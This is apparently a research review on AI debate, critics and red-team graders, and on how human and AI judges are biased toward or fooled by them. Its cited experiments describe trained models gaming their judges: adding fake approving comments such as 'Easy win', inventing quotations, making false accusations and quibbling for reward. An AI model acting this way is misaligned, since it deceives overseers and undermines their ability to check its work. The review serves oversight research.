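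In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an earlier proposal for collecting data on how people judge debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues included jargon and technical complexity among the features worth recording. But they linked these features to other biases, such as the halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's opinion of everything else about a source.

Legal jargon could also have the opposite effect, because it makes a debater sound like a lawyer, and people expect lawyers to take sides. Jargon may not have moved these judges at all, since the estimate of 7.2 points has a confidence interval from about −4 to 18. A better test would be to add jargon-heavy versions of the speeches to the label experiment suggested earlier. If jargon works by strengthening the belief that machines are objective, it should help the supposed AI more than the supposed human.

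### What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, so they couldn't find out whether a model would pick up such tactics by itself. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence on that, although their judge was a weaker AI model and the subject was mathematics.

The model that argued alone learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or by an opponent who had found no mistakes. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. In one problem, the model had to count the different orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. It overlooked most of the possibilities and answered 128 instead of 704, then added remarks such as "Logic is clean" and "Easy win". The judge accepted the answer.

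Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers never retrained the judge, so the change must have come from what it was reading. Length is only a rough measure of how carefully the judge checked, but training does seem to have taught the model to write solutions that the judge examined less closely, even though nobody had altered the judge's beliefs about machines, if it has any.

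With a critic in the debate, the model largely stopped using these tricks. The critic often pointed out steps the solution had skipped, but it also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, the critic frequently conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward for objecting.

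The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the other debater had misread the question, and wrote its accusations in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language. Allowing the other debater to reply brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but that debater also began using capital letters and making accusations.

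Models rewarded for winning also soon gave correct answers even when told to give wrong ones, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Training debaters to win can help a judge in other settings. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a model as judge and, like Khan and colleagues, asked questions about a story the judge could not read. A more skillful debater can then supply evidence the judge would otherwise lack. Debaters have less to add in mathematics because the judge already has the whole problem.

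It is unclear whether the critic needs this training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, and selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, debating against a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. Their model trained for much longer, which may have given it time to find arguments that a fixed critic couldn't answer.

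A critic may also lead a judge to check less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate brought no benefit in two of five debater-judge pairings. In those two, the AI judge checked far less after a critic had spoken, and summarized the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so the drop in checking may not be the only reason debate didn't help.

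Some of these habits would probably fail with people, who might well distrust a solution that includes a declaration of victory. Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators suggests that invented quotations are a more serious danger.

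## AI critics and AI graders working beside a human

Critique-assisted review and red-team adjudication both assign one AI to check another's work. A judge who thinks of checkers as impartial may trust the checking AI more than the AI it checks. Her trust would then favor the checker instead of cancelling out as it does when she trusts two debaters equally.

### Critics that fill in the form

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers who had an AI critic's help saw up to eight distinct criticisms, ranked by the critic's own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a criticism to copy it into their answer and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used. They may have accepted the rest without much thought, or checked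 them and seen nothing to change.

The writers of some summaries had deliberately hidden a flaw in them, and reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the reviewers' criticisms were valid. The valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%), but reviewers with help made many more criticisms. The number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that mistaken ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. With the critic's help, reviewers therefore made roughly one extra mistaken criticism for every two extra valid ones.

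A critic can also lead a reviewer to make omission errors, missing flaws that the critic doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognize some flawed answers without explaining what was wrong with them, so a reviewer shouldn't assume an answer is sound because the critic reports no flaws.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors who had its help started with a review form that the researchers had already filled in with its comments. They had to delete a comment to reject it, whereas Saunders and colleagues' reviewers had to click to adopt a criticism. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own.

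CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked without it. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors evidently removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms and accepted others.

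When contractors compared reviews of code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. A belief about machines can't easily explain this preference, because the researchers hadn't told the contractors who wrote each review. The source could still have influenced contractors who started from a form that CriticGPT had filled in, but the study didn't test that.

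The researchers also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the criticism, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism did so in 6% of cases. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, the downgrades would amount to 6% of all answers, the same rate as without criticism. The figures also don't show how many of the downgrades were deserved.

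### Evidence or a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. A team at the company has tested what to show people instead. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues introduced the project in December 2024, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues report the main experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

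Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people alone were right 75.1%. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, about which the assistant was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, a smaller share than unaided people got right, so participants had good reason not to defer to it.

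Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the assistant's work. One group saw its search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. These people were right on 79.3% of the sentences the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On sentences the assistant had misjudged, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% and 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence level also led people to repeat the assistant's errors, even when the reasoning was not shown.

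A verdict alone had no significant harmful effect. People over-relied on the assistant when the verdict came with something that made it look well founded, even though the instructions repeatedly warned them that the assistant could be misleading.

Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This removed the over-reliance, as we would expect if people trust two debaters equally. But the outputs did not help people, who may have ignored them because they had twice as much text to read as any other group.

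The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it first appears. Of the nine kinds of help, it was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of .023. Even if none of the nine had any effect, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

In a later round, when participants were more practiced, the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence level, made them less accurate than working alone (p = .004). The harm from a confident verdict is therefore better supported than the benefit of evidence.

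The AI can also slant the evidence through its choice of which quotations to show. The assistant in these experiments had no side to argue for, but a critic rewarded for winning could pick accurate quotations that all support its side.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions about which the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had answered wrongly. Since the model was right on 37.7% of the questions, its correct answers account for

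0.377 × 17.4 ≈ 6.6

of the 9.9 points gained. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, rather than by catching errors.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that seeing a model's answers makes people over-rely on it where it is least confident. The overall figures suggest a milder effect, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help. Seeing a second answer may have reminded them that the first could be wrong. Researchers from the DeepMind project have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that initially aims to build better judges, whether human, AI or a combination.

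Over-reliance can also be small. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. Each requirement gave them something specific to look for, which may have made the AI's recommendations easier to check.

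### Checking a critique or taking its word

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues used AI models as judges. They distinguish between treating a critique as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarize, and illustrate the difference with two programming problems.

In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n linked points. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything that branches from it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number s. The program treated s as too small only if it was less than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it for itself and tried a case with three points. The sizes must then add up to at least 5,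 but the program would have allowed a total of 3, so the judge changed its verdict.

In the other problem, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, credited the program with a special rule for that case although the code had none, and confidently dismissed the objection. So a judge that treats a critique as testimony doesn't necessarily believe it. This one weighed what the two sides had written without looking at the code.

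In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67% to 16% in one and from 61% to 25% in the other when the judge read a critic's opening statement as well as the proposed answer. In the other three pairings, the share was at least 78% with or without a critic. These figures cover only correct verdicts, so they include judges that skipped the checking and were still right.

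A human judge who thinks machines are neutral might be especially likely to accept a critique on the critic's word, because people tend to question a witness harder when they suspect a motive. The experiments with AI judges can't test this, and the weakest of those judges may have been unable to check the critiques. With human judges, researchers could record whether a reviewer tries the critic's counterexample before accepting the critique.

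Reviewers who read the same AI critique can also look more independent than they are. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission, then rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but the paper raises the possibility that a detailed critique anchors reviewers' ratings.

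### Ruling on an attack after seeing the grade

In red-team adjudication, an AI grader usually reads the record of an attack first and labels the attack a success or a failure, often with a score and a short explanation. A person then rules on some or all of the grades.

If an AI grader's grade appears at the top of a record, it may affect how a human reviewer interprets everything below it. If the form already has the grader's answer selected, she has to change it to disagree. Hiding the grade until she has ruled would prevent both effects, but the grader may also determine which records she sees. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader flags 40 of them along with 60 failed attacks. A reviewer who sees only the 100 flagged records could correct all 60 false alarms, but she would never see the 10 successful attacks that the grader missed.

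There is little direct evidence about people doing this job. Some of Xu and colleagues' questions came from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an overseer can spot an AI agent that is secretly doing something harmful. The majority answer from unaided people was correct 42.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the AI model. Xu and colleagues also split problems into smaller questions and asked people the ones where the model's confidence was low. This helped on several kinds of task but not on detecting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. If a grader has a similar advantage over a human reviewer, the reviewer may reasonably rely on its verdict, but she then adds little oversight.

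Suggested answers can strongly affect people even in ordinary labeling tasks. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labeled each quotation from New York discussions about COVID-19, using themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. With GPT-4's labels shown as suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. People with suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

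A simple model gives a sense of how strong this effect was. Suppose the majority adopts a share w of the suggestions automatically and otherwise decides as it would have done without them. Then

agreement = w + (1 − w) × 0.40,

so agreement of 81% to 87% means that w is between 68% and 78%. This probably overstates how automatic the process was, since some people may have considered a suggestion and found it convincing.

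The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the majority's using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed. A developer who tests a red-team grader against rulings by people who had seen its grades would likewise overestimate the grader. The measured success rate of attacks could also change, since in the labeling experiment the number of quotations labeled as being about people basing their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text.

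This effect doesn't seem to have required belief in machines. Some people saw the heading "Suggested tags from AI" and others saw only "Suggested tags", but both groups adopted most of the suggestions and found them about equally helpful. People in the second group may have guessed that the suggestions came from AI. The task was also subjective, which makes it easier for suggestions to influence people, but deciding whether a model's reply is harmful enough to count as a successful attack is subjective too.

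### What an overturn rate can reveal

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI judges flagged problems in AI-generated video ads, such as an incorrect logo or a mispronounced word, and human reviewers had to accept or reject every finding. The reviewers rejected 25% of the findings about the product's appearance and 82% of those about pronunciation, so they were not simply approving everything.

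The findings still made a large difference to what people reported. In 60 of the ads, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who worked on the same ads without the findings averaged 26%. One of these two had also reviewed the ads with the findings two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes that time and 19% without them.

The findings may have helped people see real defects, or persuaded them to accept false alarms. In a separate set of 120 scenes, labeled by people who had not seen the AI judge's output, only 46% of its product flags were correct. Reviewers who accept 75% of such flags might seem far too trusting, but the two sets of scenes probably differed. In the separate set, the judge caught about 26 of 29 defective scenes, or 90%, and wrongly flagged about 30 of the other 91, or 33%. It flagged 70% of scenes in the main review.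 If its error rates were the same there, and p is the share of scenes that were defective, then

0.90p + 0.33(1 − p) = 0.70,

which makes p about 65%. More than 80% of the flags would then have been correct, and reviewers who accepted 75% of them would have been slightly too strict. The error rates may not have been the same, however, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust. An overturn rate shows how closely people check only if someone knows how often the grader was wrong.

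Removing the findings also had a drawback. The reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads without findings but only 12% in the last 20, while the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. There was no such steady decline with the findings. UK AISI expects people who audit AI agents to have trouble staying attentive, because almost everything they see will be harmless. Automated findings might keep an auditor alert, or she might just agree with them.

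### How much review outsiders expect

People outside the process may not object if a reviewer does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants generally thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human.

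Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. In an earlier version of the study, outlined in Hermstrüwer's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the human judge conducted either a thorough review or a brief one. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

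People might expect more of a reviewer who decides whether a dangerous model is ready for release than of one in a court. But they might also know less about the review than these participants did. Someone who reads only that a person confirmed a red-team result can't tell whether that person opened the record of the attack.

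## Training judges and changing the protocol

A developer who wants judges to open the record can train them or change the protocol to make the record harder to skip. A measure might weaken judges' belief that machines are neutral, make them check more regardless of that belief, help them recognize an error when they see it, or correct a wrong verdict afterwards. Most of the evidence is about checking, and much of it comes from simulated cockpits and industrial plants.

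### Training against one kind of error

Holding judges accountable for their accuracy gives them a reason to check more, without changing what they think of machines. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students in a flight simulator made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may just have been more careful. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* also reports that reminding people they were responsible for a hiring decision didn't help.

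Holding judges accountable takes few resources, but it works only where someone later learns the right answer. It can also bias judges, because a reviewer who is blamed for every error she approves, but never for rejecting good work, will reject too much.

Practice with an aid that visibly fails is another way to increase checking. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some saw the system miss faults during training, while the others only heard that it might. Those who had seen it miss faults made fewer omission errors afterwards, but just as many commission errors. They had learned to look for faults the system missed, but not to check its diagnoses more closely.

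A judge who practices with a careless AI might similarly learn to look only for careless mistakes. To learn that an AI can be slanted, she would probably need to practice with one that argues skillfully for a wrong answer, and then find out what it omitted. This training would target her belief that machines are objective, but no known study has tried it.

Such training could also make judges distrust an AI that is usually right. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did, so a few memorable failures could outweigh many successes.

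Skitka tested a lesson about automation bias itself, in the experiment that compared students flying alone with students flying in pairs. Some crews learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The rest also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them. The crews obeyed the following numbers of wrong instructions, out of six:

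| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, plus the lesson on bias | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the lesson worked better than both of the other kinds of training. Judging by the spread of the scores, the gap between 2.59 and 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could be. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, but this made no difference.

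Even after the lesson, crews obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevented" means "eliminated". Skitka doesn't report whether the lesson also made crews ignore more of the aid's correct instructions, which would be the lesson's main drawback.

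### Warnings and blanket distrust

Disclaimers are the easiest measure to add, and they aim directly to change the belief that machines are objective. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 people read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. They rated the chatbot about as trustworthy and its answers about as credible as the other participants did. They rated it about 0.2 standard deviations less objective, but the researchers had decided in advance that any difference below 0.3 was too small to matter.

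More than half the participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the information about data sources, though excluding them didn't change the result. Because the chatbot's answers were correct, the experiment also couldn't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject wrong ones.

People may not have had much belief in machine objectivity to correct. In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either the chatbot or a scientist, and they rated the scientist as more objective. They also rated both sources as more objective when the text appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. An oversight protocol could easily show each argument all at once, but nobody has tested whether this would affect verdicts.

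Stronger warnings change how people respond, but not always for the better. For example, participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study resisted correct arguments after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A judge can follow a general warning only by doubting everything the AI claims, including the correct claims.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates this kind of suspicion from real skill. If a judge accepts a share R of right arguments and W of wrong ones, her ability to tell them apart is

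d′ = z(R) − z(W),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose she accepts 80% of right arguments and 60% of wrong ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. After a warning she demands more of every argument, and accepts 50% of right ones and 28% of wrong ones. Her d′ hasn't changed. She catches many more errors, but only by also turning away sound arguments that she used to accept. If training instead taught her to accept 80% of right arguments and 40% of wrong ones, her d′ would rise to about 1.1.

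Making judges more suspicious can still help if most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues sorted the errors of their AI judges in 20 combinations of models and protocols. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers. The weakest judge, however, rejected right answers about as often as it accepted wrong ones. A warning that helped the other judges could easily make that one worse, so a developer should find out which errors its judges make before warning them.

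Teaching judges to recognize manipulative rhetoric has a similar problem. In the detective debates, people who spotted the manipulative side chose it less often but were no more accurate. A trick is evidence against a debater only if liars use it more often than honest debaters do. If liars use jargon in 60% of debates and honest debaters in 30%, hearing it from one side doubles the odds that this side is lying. If training teaches both to use it equally often, hearing it doesn't help judges tell who is lying.

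Teaching judges to undo rhetorical tricks would probably be more useful than teaching them to penalize debaters for using them. A judge could restate a jargon-filled argument in ordinary words, or look for a third possibility when a debater insists on two, and then weigh the argument that remains. This approach would target her ability to recognize errors rather than her opinion of the debater. It would also take longer, and no known experiment has tested it on debate judges.

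### Awareness as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act relies on awareness too. Under Article 14, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. High-risk systems include AI for education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings, and AI safety components in some products.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 probably doesn't apply to a developer's own debate judges, because a system's intended use determines whether it counts as high-risk.

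Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty to address automation bias on the provider, who controls the system's interface and instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat this duty as a requirement to post a notice. They argue that the article demands measures that actually make the bias less likely. The organization that uses the system controls the overseers' workload and training, which also affect how much they rely on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier think this organization shares the duty, although this isn't explicit in the Act.

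They also see a danger of overcorrection. A provider could comply by designing a system that encourages overseers to reject its output too often. The consequences of those mistakes would then fall on the organization using the system and the people the decisions affect.

Enforcement would be difficult because a court could rarely establish from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it. The court would need many decisions by the same overseers, or an expert to check the records for signs of inattention, such as approvals a few seconds apart.

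### What judges see, and when

A judge who writes down her own view before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and any disagreement gives her a reason to check. Xu's physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. Carro and colleagues had every judge choose an answer and rate their confidence before reading a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing this helped.

The measure takes a little time, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject can only guess and may then defend her guess. Asking her what evidence would settle the question, instead of which answer is right, might avoid this.

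In a study by Recchia and colleagues, judges caught more of a model's errors when they saw its case for both answers, though they had more to read. Seeing both cases may weaken judges' belief that the model is neutral, help them recognize errors, or do both.

Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote an argument removes the cue that triggers a judge's beliefs about machines, though it doesn't change those beliefs. Hiding role names such as "critic" or "checker" does the same. But hiding the source can also remove useful information. If an AI is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and the human alternative 60%, a judge who doesn't know which she is reading can't use that record. She may also recognize an AI by its style even when the source is hidden.

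When a protocol can't hide a label, it can swap it. Suppose 60% of judges would side with a debater if neither had a label, and that calling a debater the "impartial checker" wins it another 10%. Half the judges see the label on this debater and half see it on the opponent, so the average is

½ × (70% + 50%) = 60%,

the same as without the label. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments in their debates for the same reason, and the detective debates suggest that order can matter a great deal. Swapping needs at least two judges per debate, and each of them is as biased as before. It therefore suits training, where developers can average many verdicts, better than a decision that rests on one person.

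### Making judges check the evidence

Neither an instruction to check nor a "Verify" prompt clearly worked in the simulator, so a rule that judges must check cited evidence probably needs enforcement. The software could block a verdict until the judge has opened the source, although she might open it without reading it.

Another option is to make the debater prove more. Kenton and colleagues instructed their AI judge to accept facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but to mark a solution wrong if it relied on a result from an advanced theorem or a paper without proving it. They also warned the judge that the debater might cite results that don't exist. A judge who follows this rule can't be fooled by an invented theorem, even if she never looks it up. But she will also reject correct solutions that use genuine advanced theorems without proving them. The researchers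 didn't test how the rule affected accuracy.

Where an argument contains dozens of claims, judges could check a random sample. Suppose 3 of 37 claims are false and the judge checks 10 at random. If a check always exposes a false claim, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − (27 × 26 × 25)/(37 × 36 × 35) ≈ 62%.

If a debater loses whenever the judge finds a false claim, making three false claims is a bad risk, even if she checks barely a quarter of what it writes. This works even if the judge doesn't suspect the AI, because she picks the claims to check at random. But checking individual claims won't reveal a slanted argument in which every claim is true.

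Checklists could help with slant if they include the right questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict. The idea comes from research on courtroom judges, and the paper didn't test it in debates. It reports that such methods have made different judges' decisions more alike, but judges can agree and still be wrong, especially if their checklist omits a necessary question. For a judge who thinks machines are neutral, the important question is what evidence the AI might have left out.

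A checklist takes time, and judges may fill it in by habit. A model trained on their verdicts could also learn to satisfy only the listed items. Still, some evidence supports breaking a judgment into parts. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, people did better when they saw ratings of each candidate on several factors instead of a single overall score. An AI grader in red-team adjudication could likewise report whether the model complied, how much harmful detail it gave and whether the detail was accurate, rather than only "success" or "failure".

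### Planting errors to score judges

A developer can test whether any of these measures works by planting known errors in the material and counting how many the judges catch. Skitka did this in the flight simulator. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The score measures how many errors get through, whatever the reason. Telling judges afterwards what they missed also gives them practice with failures.

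Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. Her detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. With so few errors, luck could have moved that figure a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion p from n trials, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 39% to 78%. She might miss most errors or catch more than three quarters of them. If she had caught 120 of 200, the interval would be 53% to 67%.

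The rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she found 30 real errors in the same material, a 60% detection rate implies that there were about 50, so she missed about 20. At the two ends of the interval, she would have missed about 8 or about 48.

This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Planted errors may well be easier to find, especially if the AI's training has already removed the mistakes people notice. It would be better to plant real errors that earlier reviewers missed and someone later discovered.

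Detection has to be scored together with false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 20 wrong items. Suppose our reviewer also saw 80 right items and rejected 8 of them. She then accepted 90% of the right items and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. A developer could compare that figure before and after training to see whether she had become better at telling right items from wrong ones or was only rejecting more of both.

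Planted errors could also test whether a reviewer believes machines are objective. Ten of the 20 could be careless mistakes, such as a miscopied number, and the other ten could be slanted summaries that leave out the evidence on one side. If the reviewer caught nine careless errors and only three slanted ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Slanted errors may be harder to find, so the developer would also need to show the same items to other reviewers and tell them a person wrote them. If those reviewers caught more of the slanted errors, a belief about machines would be a plausible reason the first reviewer missed them.

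Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure that none of the errors ends up in real use. It can also mislead reviewers about how often the AI is wrong. If 2% of the AI's real work is wrong but a fifth of what reviewers see contains a planted error, they may come to trust the AI far less than they should.

### Juries

A protocol with several judges can correct one person's wrong verdict, whatever caused it. After their experiments were over, Carro and colleagues estimated the benefit by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The final results of the two methods differed by only two groups,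 which provides little evidence on whether weighting helps.

Much of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. The 216 individuals in these groups became about 13 points more accurate, and the groups about 19. The groups gained more because voting exaggerates whatever tendency the judges have. If three independent judges each have a chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability

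p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but when each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 43% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when individual accuracy is above 50%, which the groups reached by the end after starting below it.

In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, which did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Among AI judges, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of one model had to reach a consensus. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

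Juries work by letting independent mistakes cancel out, so they can't remove a mistake that all the jurors share. *SLMJury* gives a formula for how much the outcome varies by chance when K judges, each with an error rate ε, vote together:

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and nine judges cut the variance to a ninth. If ρ is 1, all the judges make the same mistakes and nine are no better than one. At 0.5, even an endless supply of judges would leave half the variance in place.

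Even jurors who decide separately can share a bias. Suppose most people think machines are neutral, and an AI's impartial tone gives each of nine jurors an 80% chance of accepting a false claim. The majority will accept it 98% of the time. Paying three or nine jurors instead of one would then make the wrong verdict more likely. Weighting votes by confidence would make this worse if the AI's tone also made the jurors more confident. A developer could use a questionnaire to recruit jurors with different views of machines, but the skeptics would need enough votes, or enough confidence, to change the outcome.

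### A debate that allows for human error

When most people are wrong about a question, a protocol has to avoid depending on their answer. Hilton and Irving, of UK AISI, proposed a way to do this in 2025. They treat the human as an oracle that answers questions with some randomness. An ideal procedure would ask the human a great many questions and combine the answers, but that would take too long. Instead, two debaters argue about what the procedure would conclude, and a person answers only the questions needed to settle their dispute.

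Random errors are manageable because the procedure can ask again. Asking again doesn't help if people are consistently wrong about a question, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Hilton and Irving assume that such errors are rare, but not that anyone knows where they are:

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a set of questions on which people can't be trusted and replace the human answers with any he likes. The set can cover at most a share ε of the questions in μ.

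Suppose ε is 1% and the questions fall into 200 equally common topics. Bob can then take over two topics. If Alice's case depends on human answers about a single topic, he takes over that topic and wins. If she has three separate arguments that rest on different topics, any one of which would be enough, he can't stop them all. Bob doesn't need to know which questions people actually get wrong. If Alice can win whichever 1% he chooses, she would also win if he chose those questions, so her victory can't depend on people's errors.

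There are far too many questions for Bob to list every one he would choose. The proposal is therefore to save, before the debate starts, a copy of the AI that plays Bob, and to consult the copy whenever a question comes up. Testing the copy on a sample of questions from μ shows whether it stays within the limit. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

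This protection will also make Alice lose some debates in which she is right. A true claim may have only one good argument for it, and if the claim is about a narrow subject, every relevant question might fit within Bob's 1%.

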